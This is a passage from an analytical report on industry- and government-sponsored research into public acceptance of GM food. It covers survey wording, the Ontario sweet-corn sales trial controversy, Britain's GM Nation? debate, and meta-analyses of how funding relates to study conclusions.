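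The council's surveys also guided the industry's public relations. After the fall in 1999, its spokesman David Schmidt advised supporters to "get away from GMO terminology" and talk about biotechnology, because the words "genetically modified" and "organism" made people think of laboratories and toxic chemicals. He wanted more aggressive public relations, though he also told industry leaders to respect the public's concerns. By IFIC (2006), the eleventh report in the series, one of the survey's four stated aims was to measure how far certain benefits "resonate with the public", so the survey was testing messages as well as tracking opinion. The series also moved from telephone to web that year, so a change from earlier results could come from the new method as much as from new opinions.

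The following year IFIC's *Food Biotechnology* (2007) concluded from a decade of data that awareness goes with acceptance, and that the need to communicate "credible, science-based information" therefore remained strong. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because people who already like a technology may pay more attention to it. It also recommended the work that the council existed to do. The council's foundation was still testing presentation in 2018, when it showed 1,002 Americans different texts and logos that could tell shoppers about bioengineered ingredients and measured their reactions to each (IFIC Foundation, 2018).

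GMWatch says Thomas Hoban, a sociologist at North Carolina State University, wrote the council's questions and had also written a piece telling retailers not to worry about consumer acceptance. His review of American surveys, *Trends in Consumer Acceptance and Awareness of Biotechnology*, found that most consumers had a positive attitude. Just Food, a trade news site, reported another of his surveys, in which 67 percent of respondents said they would buy produce that needed fewer pesticides. Hoban said this was basically the same response polls had found over the past five years, but the council's figure for that question had dropped by 10 points within eight months of 1999.

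He also reported that nobody he interviewed mentioned avoiding foods with GM ingredients. A council survey about biotech wheat found the same, according to Prepared Foods' *Support for Food Biotech*. This is weaker evidence of acceptance than it may seem, because people cannot avoid food they do not know is on sale, and in October 1999 only 38 percent of the council's respondents had thought that supermarkets sold food with GM ingredients.

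The council was still a more open client than the tobacco companies had been. It published its questions, so critics could quote them, and its spokesman publicly discussed the fall in support. Researchers could also use its data. *U.S. Consumer Attitudes Toward Food Biotechnology* draws on five of the council's surveys from 1999 to 2001 to examine what made people willing to try GM food. But the paper was limited to the questions the council had asked, so it too covers willingness to try food that was tastier or needed fewer pesticides.

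### Other questions, other answers

Universities asked about the same subject in different words. Hallman, Adelaja and colleagues interviewed 1,203 Americans by telephone for Rutgers University in March and April 2001, and reported the results in *Public Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* (2002). New Jersey's agricultural experiment station, where Adelaja was director of research, paid for the work. The funder and the researchers were therefore not fully separate, but neither sold seeds. Before writing the questionnaire, the team consulted more than fifty people from companies, consumer groups, government and universities. In Britain, the pollster MORI interviewed 1,363 people in their homes for the University of East Anglia between July and September 2003, and published the results as *GM Food*.

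| Survey | Question | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| IFIC, May 2000 | Likely to buy produce modified to taste better or fresher | 54% |
| Hallman and colleagues, 2001 | Approve of creating hybrid plants by genetic modification | 58% |
| Hallman and colleagues, 2001 | Approve of it for cheaper or better-tasting produce | 74% |
| Hallman and colleagues, 2001 | Approve of genetically modifying animals | 28% |
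| Hallman and colleagues, 2001 | Approve of it for sheep whose milk could yield medicines and vaccines | 76% |
| MORI, Britain, 2003 | Support GM food | 13% |
| MORI, Britain, 2003 | Find GM food acceptable | 27% |

Naming a benefit raised approval by 16 points for plants and 48 points for animals among the same 1,203 people. The American Farm Bureau Federation, which represents farmers, included benefits in its survey questions. Of the 1,002 people it surveyed, 57 percent supported biotechnology if it improved taste and 65 percent if it improved nutrition, according to Steinberg's *Debate Heats Up On GM Foods*.

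The food industry council found 20 points less support for better-tasting genetically modified produce than Rutgers did, the opposite of what we would expect if the sponsor's interest explained the difference. The likely reason is that the council asked whether people would buy a product, while the Rutgers team asked whether they approved of it, and people can approve of a product without intending to buy it.

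Schmidt was right that the name mattered. Hallman and colleagues asked people for the first thought or image that came to mind, and 10 percent gave a negative one for "biotechnology", the word the industry's surveys used, compared with 21 percent for "genetic engineering" and 25 percent for "genetic modification". Torgersen's European figures from 1991 had shown the same preference.

The two American surveys differ most on labels. Nine out of ten people in the Rutgers survey said GM food should carry a label. In the council's October 1999 survey, 50 percent agreed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, that labels were unnecessary, and 45 percent sided with its critics. As Croasdale describes it, the council's question set the FDA's view against that of its critics, so people who trusted the FDA had a reason to take its side. The Rutgers question had the opposite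 weakness, because people could favour a label without considering its cost. Only 53 percent said they would take the time to look for food labelled as not GM, and 45 percent were willing to pay more for it.

Even a careful survey can produce results that both supporters and critics of genetically modified food can quote. In the Rutgers survey, 61 percent of respondents agreed that "unjustified fears about genetic modification have seriously blocked the development of beneficial foods". But 75 percent agreed that the potential danger was so great that strict regulation was necessary, so at least 36 percent agreed with both statements. They may have meant that some fears are unjustified and others are not, or found it easier to agree with whatever the interviewer read out. Hallman and colleagues warned that phrasing can change answers considerably where people do not hold strong opinions,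 and fewer than a third of their respondents had ever discussed biotechnology with anyone.

In MORI's survey, twice as many people found GM food acceptable as supported it, which fits Renn's distinction between tolerating a technology and viewing it positively. On both questions, more people answered negatively than positively. When asked about support, 36 percent opposed GM food and 39 percent neither supported nor opposed it.

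MORI compared this result with polls it had conducted for two opponents of GM crops. A 1996 poll for Greenpeace found 31 percent in support and 50 percent opposed, and a 1998 poll for the campaign group GeneWatch found 22 and 58 percent. The wording was slightly different then, and the Greenpeace poll was by telephone, so the trend is uncertain. But the Greenpeace poll found more support than any later poll in MORI's table, which is not what a funding effect would produce.

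The order of questions may also affect the answers. In June 2003 MORI asked the same question about support in its regular survey, and 46 percent were opposed. Opposition was 10 points lower in the university's survey soon afterwards, a gap too large to be due to chance. The university's interviewers had first asked people how concerned they were about issues such as radioactive waste, which may have made GM food seem less worrying by comparison.

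### Sweet corn at a farm shop

What people say in surveys often differs from what they buy, so Douglas Powell, a food safety researcher at the University of Guelph in Canada, tested what people would buy. For three summers from 2000, Jeff Wilson grew GM and ordinary sweet corn side by side on his farm in Ontario. The GM corn was a "Bt" variety, which produces an insecticidal protein from a soil bacterium and so needs less spraying. Wilson sold both kinds in his farm shop for $4.99 a dozen, in bins about 60 centimetres apart. The bins were labelled "Genetically Engineered Bt Sweet Corn" and "Regular Sweet Corn", and staff kept them filled to the same level.

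Powell, Blaine and Chapman (2003), in *Enhancing Consumer Confidence in Agricultural Biotechnology and Genetically Engineered Food*, give the sales.

| Year | GM cobs | Regular cobs | GM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 8,160 | 5,430 | 60% |
| 2001 | 10,380 | 4,350 | 70% |
| 2002 | 11,700 | 6,660 | 64% |

*Agronomic and consumer considerations for Bt and conventional sweet-corn* (Powell, Blaine and colleagues, 2003) reported the first year's figures in the *British Food Journal*, which named it the journal's most outstanding paper of 2004. The trade site FoodNavigator reported the result under the headline *Consumers prefer GM over conventional, new study* (2003). The journal article was more cautious and described "the experience of one farmer on one farm".

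The design had advantages over a telephone poll, because customers spent their own money and the label used the blunter term that the industry's advisers wanted to avoid. But the sales figures were for cobs, and they do not show how many shoppers preferred each kind. Some families buy several dozen, and many customers bought six of each kind to compare them. The researchers asked only 34 customers whether they would buy the GM corn or had bought it, and 69 percent said yes. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that these shoppers also knew and trusted Wilson.

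The project was meant both to examine how people decide in a real shop and to "enhance consumer trust and confidence" in food production and GM food. The researchers handed out pamphlets, ran tours and offered free tastings, and then counted sales. There was no comparison shop without these activities, so strong sales of the GM corn could have meant either that people had accepted it all along or that the activities had worked.

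In his book *Secret Ingredients*, the *Toronto Star* reporter Stuart Laidlaw wrote that on several visits during the trial he had seen a sign over the regular corn that read "Would You Eat Wormy Sweet Corn?", which the journal article had not mentioned. The sign over the GM corn was headed "Here's What Went into Producing Quality Sweet Corn". In 2006 GMWatch published a photograph of the first sign, and the geneticist Joe Cummins wrote to the journal asking it to withdraw the article and the award. Cummins also objected that the shop had stocked leaflets by industry lobby groups and nothing from critics. The journal printed his letter with Powell's reply under the heading *Editor's note* (2006).

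Powell accepted that the sign had been there. He said Wilson's customers talked about worms, and that Wilson had lost about $25,000 on sweet corn in 1997, when the weather favoured the insects. The handwritten signs listed the treatments each crop had received, and the staff had changed them the following week. He said nobody except the one journalist had remarked on the wormy corn, though he admitted the interviewers had not asked. He denied stocking lobby literature, saying the only leaflet he knew of was one he and a colleague had written. He added that a supporter of GM food could equally complain that the words "genetically engineered" put people off.

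Powell's best argument was that the GM corn sold even better in 2001, when the researchers deliberately played down the project. But his earlier article weakens this argument. In it, he and his colleagues had written that worms damaged the regular corn more that year, which may have raised the GM share, and that returning customers seemed to remember the signs from the first season.

Powell's reply also quotes the large placard in the shop, which is more damaging than the handwritten sign because nobody disputes it. The placard said that GM corn needs fewer insecticides, "thus minimizing environmental impact", and said of conventional pesticides, "harm to beneficial insects observed". It gave no drawback of the GM corn. Powell wrote that the aim had been "to understand consumer preference, not shape it", which is hard to reconcile with the programme's published goals.

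In 2008 about 40 academics asked the journal to retract the article. Corbyn (2008) reported in *Researchers call on journal to retract paper on GM food* that they relied on a computer scientist who had enlarged a photograph from one of the study's authors. They said it appeared to show the wormy-corn sign still in place later in the trial. Powell doubted that this was new evidence. The editor, Chris Griffith, refused to retract the article and said the critics should perhaps "undertake their own research to prove or disprove the original findings".

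Griffith's suggestion was reasonable, since a new trial could have used plain signs on some days and the original ones on others. But it did not address the complaint that readers of the article could not have known about the signs. Many of Wilson's customers were probably happy to buy GM corn, but the 60 percent figure is harder to trust because the signs, the placard and the pamphlets all pushed it in the same direction.

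### Opponents' questions

In February 2010 Consumers Union, the non-profit publisher of the magazine *Consumer Reports*, asked 998 Americans how concerned they were about "organic food crops that are contaminated by genetic engineering". The possible answers were extremely, very, somewhat and not at all concerned. The word "contaminated" implies that GM pollen does harm, much as the food industry's word "enhanced" implies that biotechnology does good. The question also presupposes that contamination has already happened.

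Three of the four possible answers counted as concern. On 2 March 2010, a day before the deadline for public comments on whether the government should allow GM alfalfa, Consumers Union announced that 58 percent of people, and two-thirds of those who bought organic food, were concerned. In the heading, it said the results contradicted the government's position that consumers did not care. Its senior scientist, Michael Hansen, said that "consumers care greatly".

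Biofortified, a blog that favours genetic engineering, reproduced the full table. It showed that 11 percent were extremely concerned, 13 percent very concerned, 34 percent somewhat concerned and 41 percent not concerned at all. Hansen's statement therefore fits about a quarter of the sample. Biofortified criticised Consumers Union for grouping the "somewhat concerned" with the more concerned, but then grouped them with the unconcerned itself and announced that 75 percent cared little or not at all.

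Biofortified also predicted that the word "contaminated" would raise concern even about pollen from ordinary hybrid crops, which organic farmers may use. Neither Biofortified nor Consumers Union tested this, although a split ballot would have cost little more than the poll. Readers could see the problem only because Consumers Union had published the question and the full table.

### "GM Nation?"

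Opinion polls recorded quick answers from people who mostly knew little about GM food. In Britain, an official advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, recommended in 2001 that the government hold a wide public debate before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed, and the debate, called "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks in June and July 2003.

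Ministers paid for the debate but gave control of it to an independent steering board whose members ranged from supporters to opponents. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that eleven government advisers called the first budget of £250,000 "derisory" and feared that the exercise would look like public relations. The budget later rose to £500,000.

The board wanted the public to decide what the debate was about. In November 2002 it held nine workshops, eight of them for people with no previous involvement in the subject, and used what participants said to design the materials. The drone company, the Nevada Initiative and the nuclear meetings all lacked this safeguard against a sponsor choosing the question.

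The main debate consisted of a website and about 600 public meetings, from six large national events to gatherings in village halls. The organisers received more than 36,500 feedback forms. According to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, 54 percent of respondents wanted GM crops never to be grown in the UK, 2 percent found them acceptable in all circumstances, and 8 percent were happy to eat GM food.

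People who fill in a form about GM crops are not a cross-section of the country. GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (2003) reprints a *New Scientist* report that observers at the meetings had counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person, and that groups such as the Women's Institutes had urged their members to attend. The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented GM companies, claimed that statistical analysis showed nearly 80 percent of the forms were "orchestrated by campaigning groups". The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this, McCarthy reported. The council used cluster analysis, which groups forms with similar answers. People who share an opinion also give similar answers, so this method alone cannot show that anyone told them what to write.

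The board had expected the problem, so as a check it recruited 77 people from a broad range of backgrounds into ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between the meetings, members read the official materials and anything else they could find, and kept a diary. They filled in the same feedback form at both meetings.

At first these people had less definite views than those at the open meetings. They were more willing to believe that GM crops could have benefits, and many had no opinion on some points. After two weeks they were more convinced of the benefits for medicine and developing countries, but also more worried about all the commonly mentioned risks and more certain that nobody knew the long-term health effects. They wanted to delay GM crops but not ban them. The steering board reported that the more people engage with the subject, "the harder their attitudes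 and more intense their concerns".

Four years later the American food industry's council concluded the opposite, that awareness goes with acceptance. The council compared awareness and acceptance in its surveys, while the board followed the same people over time, which is a better way to learn how information affects attitudes. But the board had no control group that answered the questions twice without reading anything in between. It also reported that most participants had relied on second-hand accounts of research, "often from interested parties", so their attitudes may have hardened because of what they happened to read.

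The board went further and used the small groups to argue that the general public was not completely different from an unrepresentative activist minority. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged this claim in the journal *Nature*. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the organisers then played down the claim and stressed how views had changed over the two weeks. They were right to do so, because even a random sample of 77 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the groups' answers differed from those at the open meetings on several points.

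### The evaluators' verdict

The debate also had official evaluators, including Nick Pidgeon, who worked without payment from the board. In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) write that they had been following the advisory commission for about 18 months and offered their services, and that the board accepted because it could not afford an evaluation of its own. Grant later said that the government had shown no enthusiasm for an evaluation.

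The evaluators attended workshops and meetings, sent questionnaires to participants, interviewed board members and monitored the press. They judged the debate against three sets of criteria: the board's own objectives, participants' views of what was good and bad about the events, and a published list, which Rowe had helped to write, that included representativeness, independence and influence on policy. The board's objectives were hard to use because one was to be "innovative" and the evaluators received the final version only after the first workshop. The contractors were uneasy when they learned that their work would be evaluated.

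Just after the public debate, a MORI survey put the attitude questions from the debate's feedback form to a representative sample, which allowed a direct comparison between participants and the public. Participants were more negative about GM food than the country as a whole, and outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested. This helped the industry's case on one point, but the survey did not show that the public favoured GM food. About 85 percent of respondents thought that people did not know enough about the long-term effects of GM food on health.

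Rowe and colleagues also found that participants had enjoyed the events they studied and generally thought them fair and competently run, but that there had been too little time and money. The debate had only a minor influence, because the government later set its policy with no clear input from the results, as many participants had suspected it would. A cross-party committee of MPs called the exercise "an opportunity missed", according to ePolitix's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003), and blamed the small budget and tight deadline.

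Because the government had given up control of the questions and the report, it could not use the debate to promote GM crops. It still controlled the budget, the timetable and the decision, so an unwelcome conclusion did it little harm.

### The Food Standards Agency's dialogue

The government tried again six years later, in November 2009, when the Food Standards Agency, the official food safety regulator, appointed a steering group to run a dialogue called "Food: the use of GM", with a budget of £500,000. The agency wanted the public to discuss GM food and say what information they needed to make informed choices. John Curtice chaired the group, and its vice-chair was Brian Wynne, a sociologist who had long criticised researchers for treating refusal of a technology as a pathology.

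Helen Wallace, the director of GeneWatch UK, resigned from the group in late May 2010, while it was still considering which contractor to hire. She called the planned dialogue "nothing more than a PR exercise on behalf of the GM industry". Food Safety News' *UK Food Standards Agency on Hot Seat Over GMOs* (2010) relays a report in *The Observer* about emails between the agency and the Agricultural Biotechnology Council. The emails showed that the council had inserted key sentences that strengthened the case for GM food into an agency report on the GM market and its regulation. GeneWatch also said that one of the short-listed contractors did "reputation management" for the GM industry, according to GMWatch's *New GM dialogue resignation welcomed* (2010).

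Neither point proves that the dialogue would have been biased, since the emails concerned a different document and the agency had not yet chosen a contractor. But sentences written by the council had appeared under the agency's name, and the agency would now be responsible for informing the public about the same subject.

Wynne resigned about a week after Wallace, for different reasons. Lancaster University's *Resignation of Professor Brian Wynne from the Steering Group* (2010) lists them. At a meeting on 27 May the agency's chair, Lord Rooker, a former agriculture minister, had called the public "anti-science". Wynne rejected the agency's claim to be neutral. He thought it favoured GM food before any formal decision, by treating the subject as purely scientific and ignoring other ways to secure the world's food supply. He also objected that the dialogue was not accountable to ministers and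 had no clear connection to policy. He said the agency would collect the public's opinions and questions without having to answer them.

In his resignation letter, quoted in *The Limits of Sound Science* (Thompson and Millstone, 2010), Wynne was sure that the dialogue would include and document views other than support for GM food. He expected the agency to dismiss those views afterwards because it would count only scientific arguments. Checking the handouts for errors, as the Market Research Standards Board wanted after the nuclear meetings, would not have addressed this objection. Thompson and Millstone agree with Wynne, who sat on the advisory board of their research centre.

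A food safety regulator could reasonably answer that safety is a scientific question and that it has no authority over trade or farming policy. Fruitnet reported a briefer public reply, in which a spokeswoman said that it was "business as usual" and that 11 other members remained. Most of the group stayed, which is some evidence against Wallace's charge but does not address Wynne's argument about the scope of the dialogue.

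Thompson and Millstone wondered whether the new coalition government, which was looking for spending to cut, would end the exercise. The government cancelled it later that year.

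## What the historical cases share, and how much sponsorship changes results

Companies and governments had been paying for acceptance research for more than thirty years by 2010, when the British government cancelled its second dialogue on GM food. The arrangements differed in who wrote the materials and who could publish the results. Nevada and GM food each have two rows in the table because sponsors in those cases divided control in different ways.

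| Case | Who paid | Who wrote the materials | Who could publish | What the sponsor kept back | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1977–1999 | Cigarette companies | The companies, their lawyers and hired scholars | The companies | Findings on prices; smokers' liking for smoke-free rooms | Lawsuits and whistle-blowers |
| Nevada, industry campaign | Nuclear electricity companies | Campaign consultants | The industry | The campaign plan and its polls | A leaked letter and strategy papers |
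| Nevada, state studies | The same companies, through federal grants | The state's contractors and university researchers | The state | No survey results, as far as the record shows | Federal audits, which found misspent grants |
| British nuclear meetings, 2007 | The government | A research firm, with late changes by officials | The government | From participants, a warning about new waste; from the firm, some comments on drafts | Greenpeace's complaint and a standards board's ruling |
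| American GM food surveys, from 1997 | The food industry | The industry's information council | The council | From one press release, the figures before the fall in support | The council's own earlier figures |
| "GM Nation?", 2003 | The British government | A board of supporters and opponents, after public workshops | The board | Nothing known | Official evaluators, who reported its weaknesses |

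Most of the sponsors that wanted a technology accepted treated opposition as a defect in the public. The US Energy Department paid for research that treated fear of nuclear power as an irrational phobia. A cigarette industry paper urged companies to mold opinion before negative attitudes hardened, and the chair of Britain's food regulator called the public "anti-science". Research that sets out to correct the public's mistake, as the phobia study did, cannot conclude that the public was right.

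There were exceptions, such as the British business department, which wrote in 2008 that concerns about nuclear power did not come from a lack of knowledge. Opponents also asked questions in ways that favored their conclusions. Consumers Union asked about crops "contaminated" by genetic engineering, and Nevada's researchers, within days of an earthquake, asked about dropping Yucca Mountain.

As the two Nevada programmes showed, knowing who controlled a study's materials is more useful to a reader than knowing who paid for it. The British government paid for both the GM debate of 2003 and the nuclear meetings of 2007, but it gave a mixed board control of the first and let its own officials make the last changes to the materials for the second. Ministers did not welcome the board's report, while the nuclear meetings produced a narrow lead for the government's policy. The difference in control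 may not explain the difference in results, because the public may have disliked GM crops more than reactors.

The tobacco industry was the most secretive sponsor and the clearest case of selective release. Its companies withheld work on health as well as studies of prices and smoke-free rooms. According to *Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019), a former research director at Philip Morris testified in 2016 that the company's own studies had shown decades earlier that smokers who switched to "light" cigarettes compensated by smoking differently and gained no health benefit. The company did not release the studies. Gilmore and colleagues add that lawyers controlled some of the industry's research so that the companies could hide the findings. The food industry's council, by contrast, published its percentages and relied on a cheerful headline.

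Private sponsors' secrets came out through leaks and lawsuits, which depend on luck or on an injury serious enough to sue over. Public sponsors faced auditors, courts and a professional complaint, and Greenpeace could request the British department's correspondence, though the department refused. But a government can make the decision itself whatever the research finds, which a company usually cannot do.

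It is harder to show that any of this research helped sponsors persuade people. In Nevada, the industry's pollsters measured opinion before and after the advertisements and found no change in opposition. The tobacco companies considered the trials of Project Mayfly successful, but they were judging their own campaign. But a sponsor can gain without changing public opinion. ICOSI's case against advertising limits, which left out METRA's finding on prices, had to convince only European officials.

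Most of these cases became known because something went wrong and somebody objected, which seriously limits the comparison. Nobody has a reason to sue, leak or complain when a company commissions a fair survey, reads it and changes its plans, and a survey that a company successfully hides leaves no trace. The cases therefore show how sponsors can distort acceptance research, but not how often they do. Estimating that requires comparing the conclusions of a large set of studies, grouped by who paid for them.

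### Sponsored and independent studies in medicine and food

The most lopsided result comes from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) collected 106 English-language reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of them. Authors had ties if they were known to have received industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

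Barnes and Bero then allowed for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. The author's tie was the only factor associated with the no-harm conclusion. The odds of that conclusion, meaning the chance of reaching it divided by the chance of not reaching it, were 88 times as high when the author had such a tie. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 16 to 477. The estimate is therefore imprecise, but even 16 would be a very large effect.

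Medicines give a more typical picture, and a far larger sample. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, pooled earlier comparisons of company-sponsored and other studies of drugs and medical devices. It included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 of every 100 independent trials reported that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Both differences were statistically significant, although the reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

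The reviewers also looked for flaws that might explain the gap. Sponsored trials were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, following them up or reporting the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83.

More recent trials suggest that the degree of industry involvement matters too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. These percentages probably overstate how often sponsored trials succeed, because the sample was drawn from the most cited trials of the period, and a trial that finds a useful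 new drug attracts citations.

The evidence in surgery is mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven earlier studies, of which five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not. Only two of the eleven had searched for trials systematically.

Research on food has produced the widest range of estimates. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined papers on soft drinks, juice and milk published from 1999 to 2003. Katan (2007) summarises the numbers in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* Of 206 publications, 24 were funded only by the makers of the drink studied, and 52 declared no industry support. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher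 when the manufacturer had paid. Among intervention studies, none of the 16 funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016) pooled eight reports covering 340 studies and found that sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.72. That miss is weak evidence that nutrition differs from medicine, because the estimate is almost the same as Cochrane's 1.34 for medicine and the wider interval mainly reflects the smaller number of studies. A study cited in *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found only 3.2 percent more positive findings in industry-funded work, but a positive finding does not necessarily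 help the sponsor.

Lisa Bero co-wrote the passive smoking study, the Cochrane review and the 2016 nutrition study, so these estimates do not come from entirely separate teams. But a researcher determined to find a funding effect would probably not have published the nutrition result as non-significant.

The gap for meat is much larger. In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) classified the conclusions of 500 studies of meat and health before checking who had paid for them. Of the 78 studies with declared industry ties, 54 were favourable to meat, compared with 28 of the 323 without ties. Ties were unclear in the other 99.

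Teimouri and colleagues found that 69 percent of studies with ties were favourable, compared with 9 percent of the others, so studies with ties were about eight times as likely to be favourable. They describe these studies as 16 times more likely to be favourable, but their figure of 16.4 is a ratio of odds, after allowing for study design and quality. Differences in measured quality did not explain the large gap between the two groups.

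*The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* reports a similar contrast in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. Findings favoured the food industry in 55.6 percent of the 196 papers with industry involvement and in 9.7 percent of 196 papers chosen at random from those without it.

### GM crops and social media

Studies of GM crops are closer to acceptance research, because deployers cite them to tell the public that the food is safe. Diels, Cunha and colleagues, in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, analysed 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM products. Forty-one articles had at least one author who worked for the industry, and all 41 were favourable. Of the other 53, 39 were favourable. Industry funding alone showed no link with the conclusions, but only six articles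 declared funding from an interested company, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Just over half of the 94 articles gave no funding source.

In *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016) examined 672 articles on how well insect-resistant crops control pests and how long that control lasts. They could determine whether 579 of the articles had industry ties. Outcomes favoured the companies in 54 percent of articles with ties and 36 percent of those without.

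| Subject | Favourable to industry, with ties | Favourable to industry, without ties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat and health, 2014–2023 | 69% | 9% | 8.0 |
| Ten nutrition journals, 2018 | 56% | 10% | 5.7 |
| Insect-resistant crops | 54% | 36% | 1.5 |
| Safety and nutrition of GM food | 100% | 74% | 1.4 |

The ratios depend heavily on how often independent studies favour the industry. Every study of GM food by industry authors was favourable, as were 74 percent of the others, so the ratio could not exceed 1.4. In the meat research, most independent studies were unfavourable, which made a much larger ratio possible. A single number for the funding effect would therefore mislead anyone who applied it to another field.

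Opponents of GM food also sponsor studies. *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* looked at 35 studies that people cite against GM food. All 35 declared no competing interests, but four had ties through funding or employment. Three came from one group, whose work was supported by a committee financed by a foundation that backs campaigns against GM crops. The article compares these studies with Sanchez's count of research on GM food safety. Guillemaud and colleagues point out that Sanchez worked for an organisation that GM crop companies fund.

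Social media research shows how many industry ties readers may miss when researchers do not declare them. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for funding, employment or joint work that linked the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' own rules cover. They found such links for 49 percent of the articles, but a reader could identify an industry link from the article itself in only 20 percent.

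This broad measure of influence counts one author's past collaboration with a Google employee as a tie even if the article is about Facebook. Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had any tie. The study did not test whether articles with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies, but it found that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. A company that would rather the public discussed careless users than its own design benefits from that balance even if every article is correct. Articles with ties also received about twice as much attention, though privileged access to company data could explain some of the difference.

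### Direct tests on attitude surveys

Hardly anyone has sorted attitude surveys by funder in the same way. The nearest work is on GM food. In *Consumers’ Evaluation of Biotechnology in Food Products*, Hess, Lagerkvist and colleagues (2013) collected the answers to individual survey questions rather than the headline result of each study. Because surveys use different scales, they had judges convert the answers to a common one, in random order and more than once. They could then see which features of a question went with more favourable answers.

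*Consumers' evaluation of biotechnologically modified food products* (Hess, Lagerkvist and colleagues, 2016), the later version, covered 1,713 questions from 214 studies. Questions with positive or negative connotations about biotechnology tended to go with evaluations that leaned the same way. This pattern held across the literature, not just in a few notorious questions. But it is a correlation, and researchers in a country hostile to GM food may ask more about risks because the public there is already worried about them.

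Cellule de veille OGM's *Méta-analyse visant à mesurer l'évaluation par les consommateurs des biotechnologies alimentaires* (2013), a summary of the 2013 work, comes closer to a test of funding. It reports that publications from joint university and industry projects gave more positive measures of consumer opinion than any other type of publication. A funding effect would produce this pattern, but so could companies joining projects on the products that consumers were most likely to want. The summary also does not give the size of the difference, and the category mixes funding with collaboration.

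According to the same summary, web surveys produced markedly more negative evaluations than other kinds, so the American food industry's council probably lowered its figures when it moved its survey from telephone to web in 2006. A sponsor concerned only with a good headline would have avoided that change.

The disputes over nuclear power and GM food also allow a few rough comparisons between sponsors. Polls that rival sponsors ran on Yucca Mountain and on support for GM food did not lean consistently towards whoever had paid for them. The American nuclear trade group's polls do lean towards their sponsor, almost always showing more support than opposition. The wording and dates differ in all these comparisons, so they can't rule out a funding effect, but they suggest that who paid for a survey is a poor guide to which way it will lean, and by how much.

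### Hidden polls and chosen words

A sponsor can raise a published figure by hiding unfavourable polls or by wording questions favourably. For example, if exactly half of the public supports a technology, a sponsor could pay for five polls, ask 1,000 people the same fair question each time, and publish only the poll with the highest support.

A sponsor could run five random polls of 1,000 people each and publish only the highest result. If true support is 50 percent, the standard error, which is the typical amount by which random sampling makes a poll miss the true figure, is the square root of (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The highest of five results lies on average 1.163 standard errors above the true figure, so the published poll will show, on average, 50 + (1.163 × 1.58) = 51.8 percent. The sponsor can almost always announce a majority, because the chance that all five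 polls come out below half is about 1 in 32.

| Polls taken | People in each | Average support in the best poll |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 51.8% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 53.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| 5 | 100 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 50 | 58.2% |

Hiding 99 polls out of 100 would gain the sponsor only 4 points, at great expense. Small samples are much easier to exploit, so a single survey of 50 neighbours warrants more suspicion than a national poll.

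Wording can change results far more than hiding polls does. In the nuclear experiment by Abdulla and colleagues, showing participants the names of energy sources changed the average share of the electricity supply they gave to nuclear power by 7 points. In the Rutgers survey, naming a benefit raised approval of GM plants by 16 points, nearly nine times what the sponsor gains by hiding four large polls.

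In 2012 the food industry's council asked 750 Americans for their general opinion of plant biotechnology. Food Safety News' *Consumers trust food biotechnology food safety survey finds* (2012) reported that 38 percent were favourable, 20 percent unfavourable and 26 percent neither. In 2000, 69 percent had told the council they would probably buy produce that needed fewer pesticides. Chance sampling cannot account for the 31-point gap, but opinion may have changed over those twelve years, and general opinion is not the same as willingness to buy.

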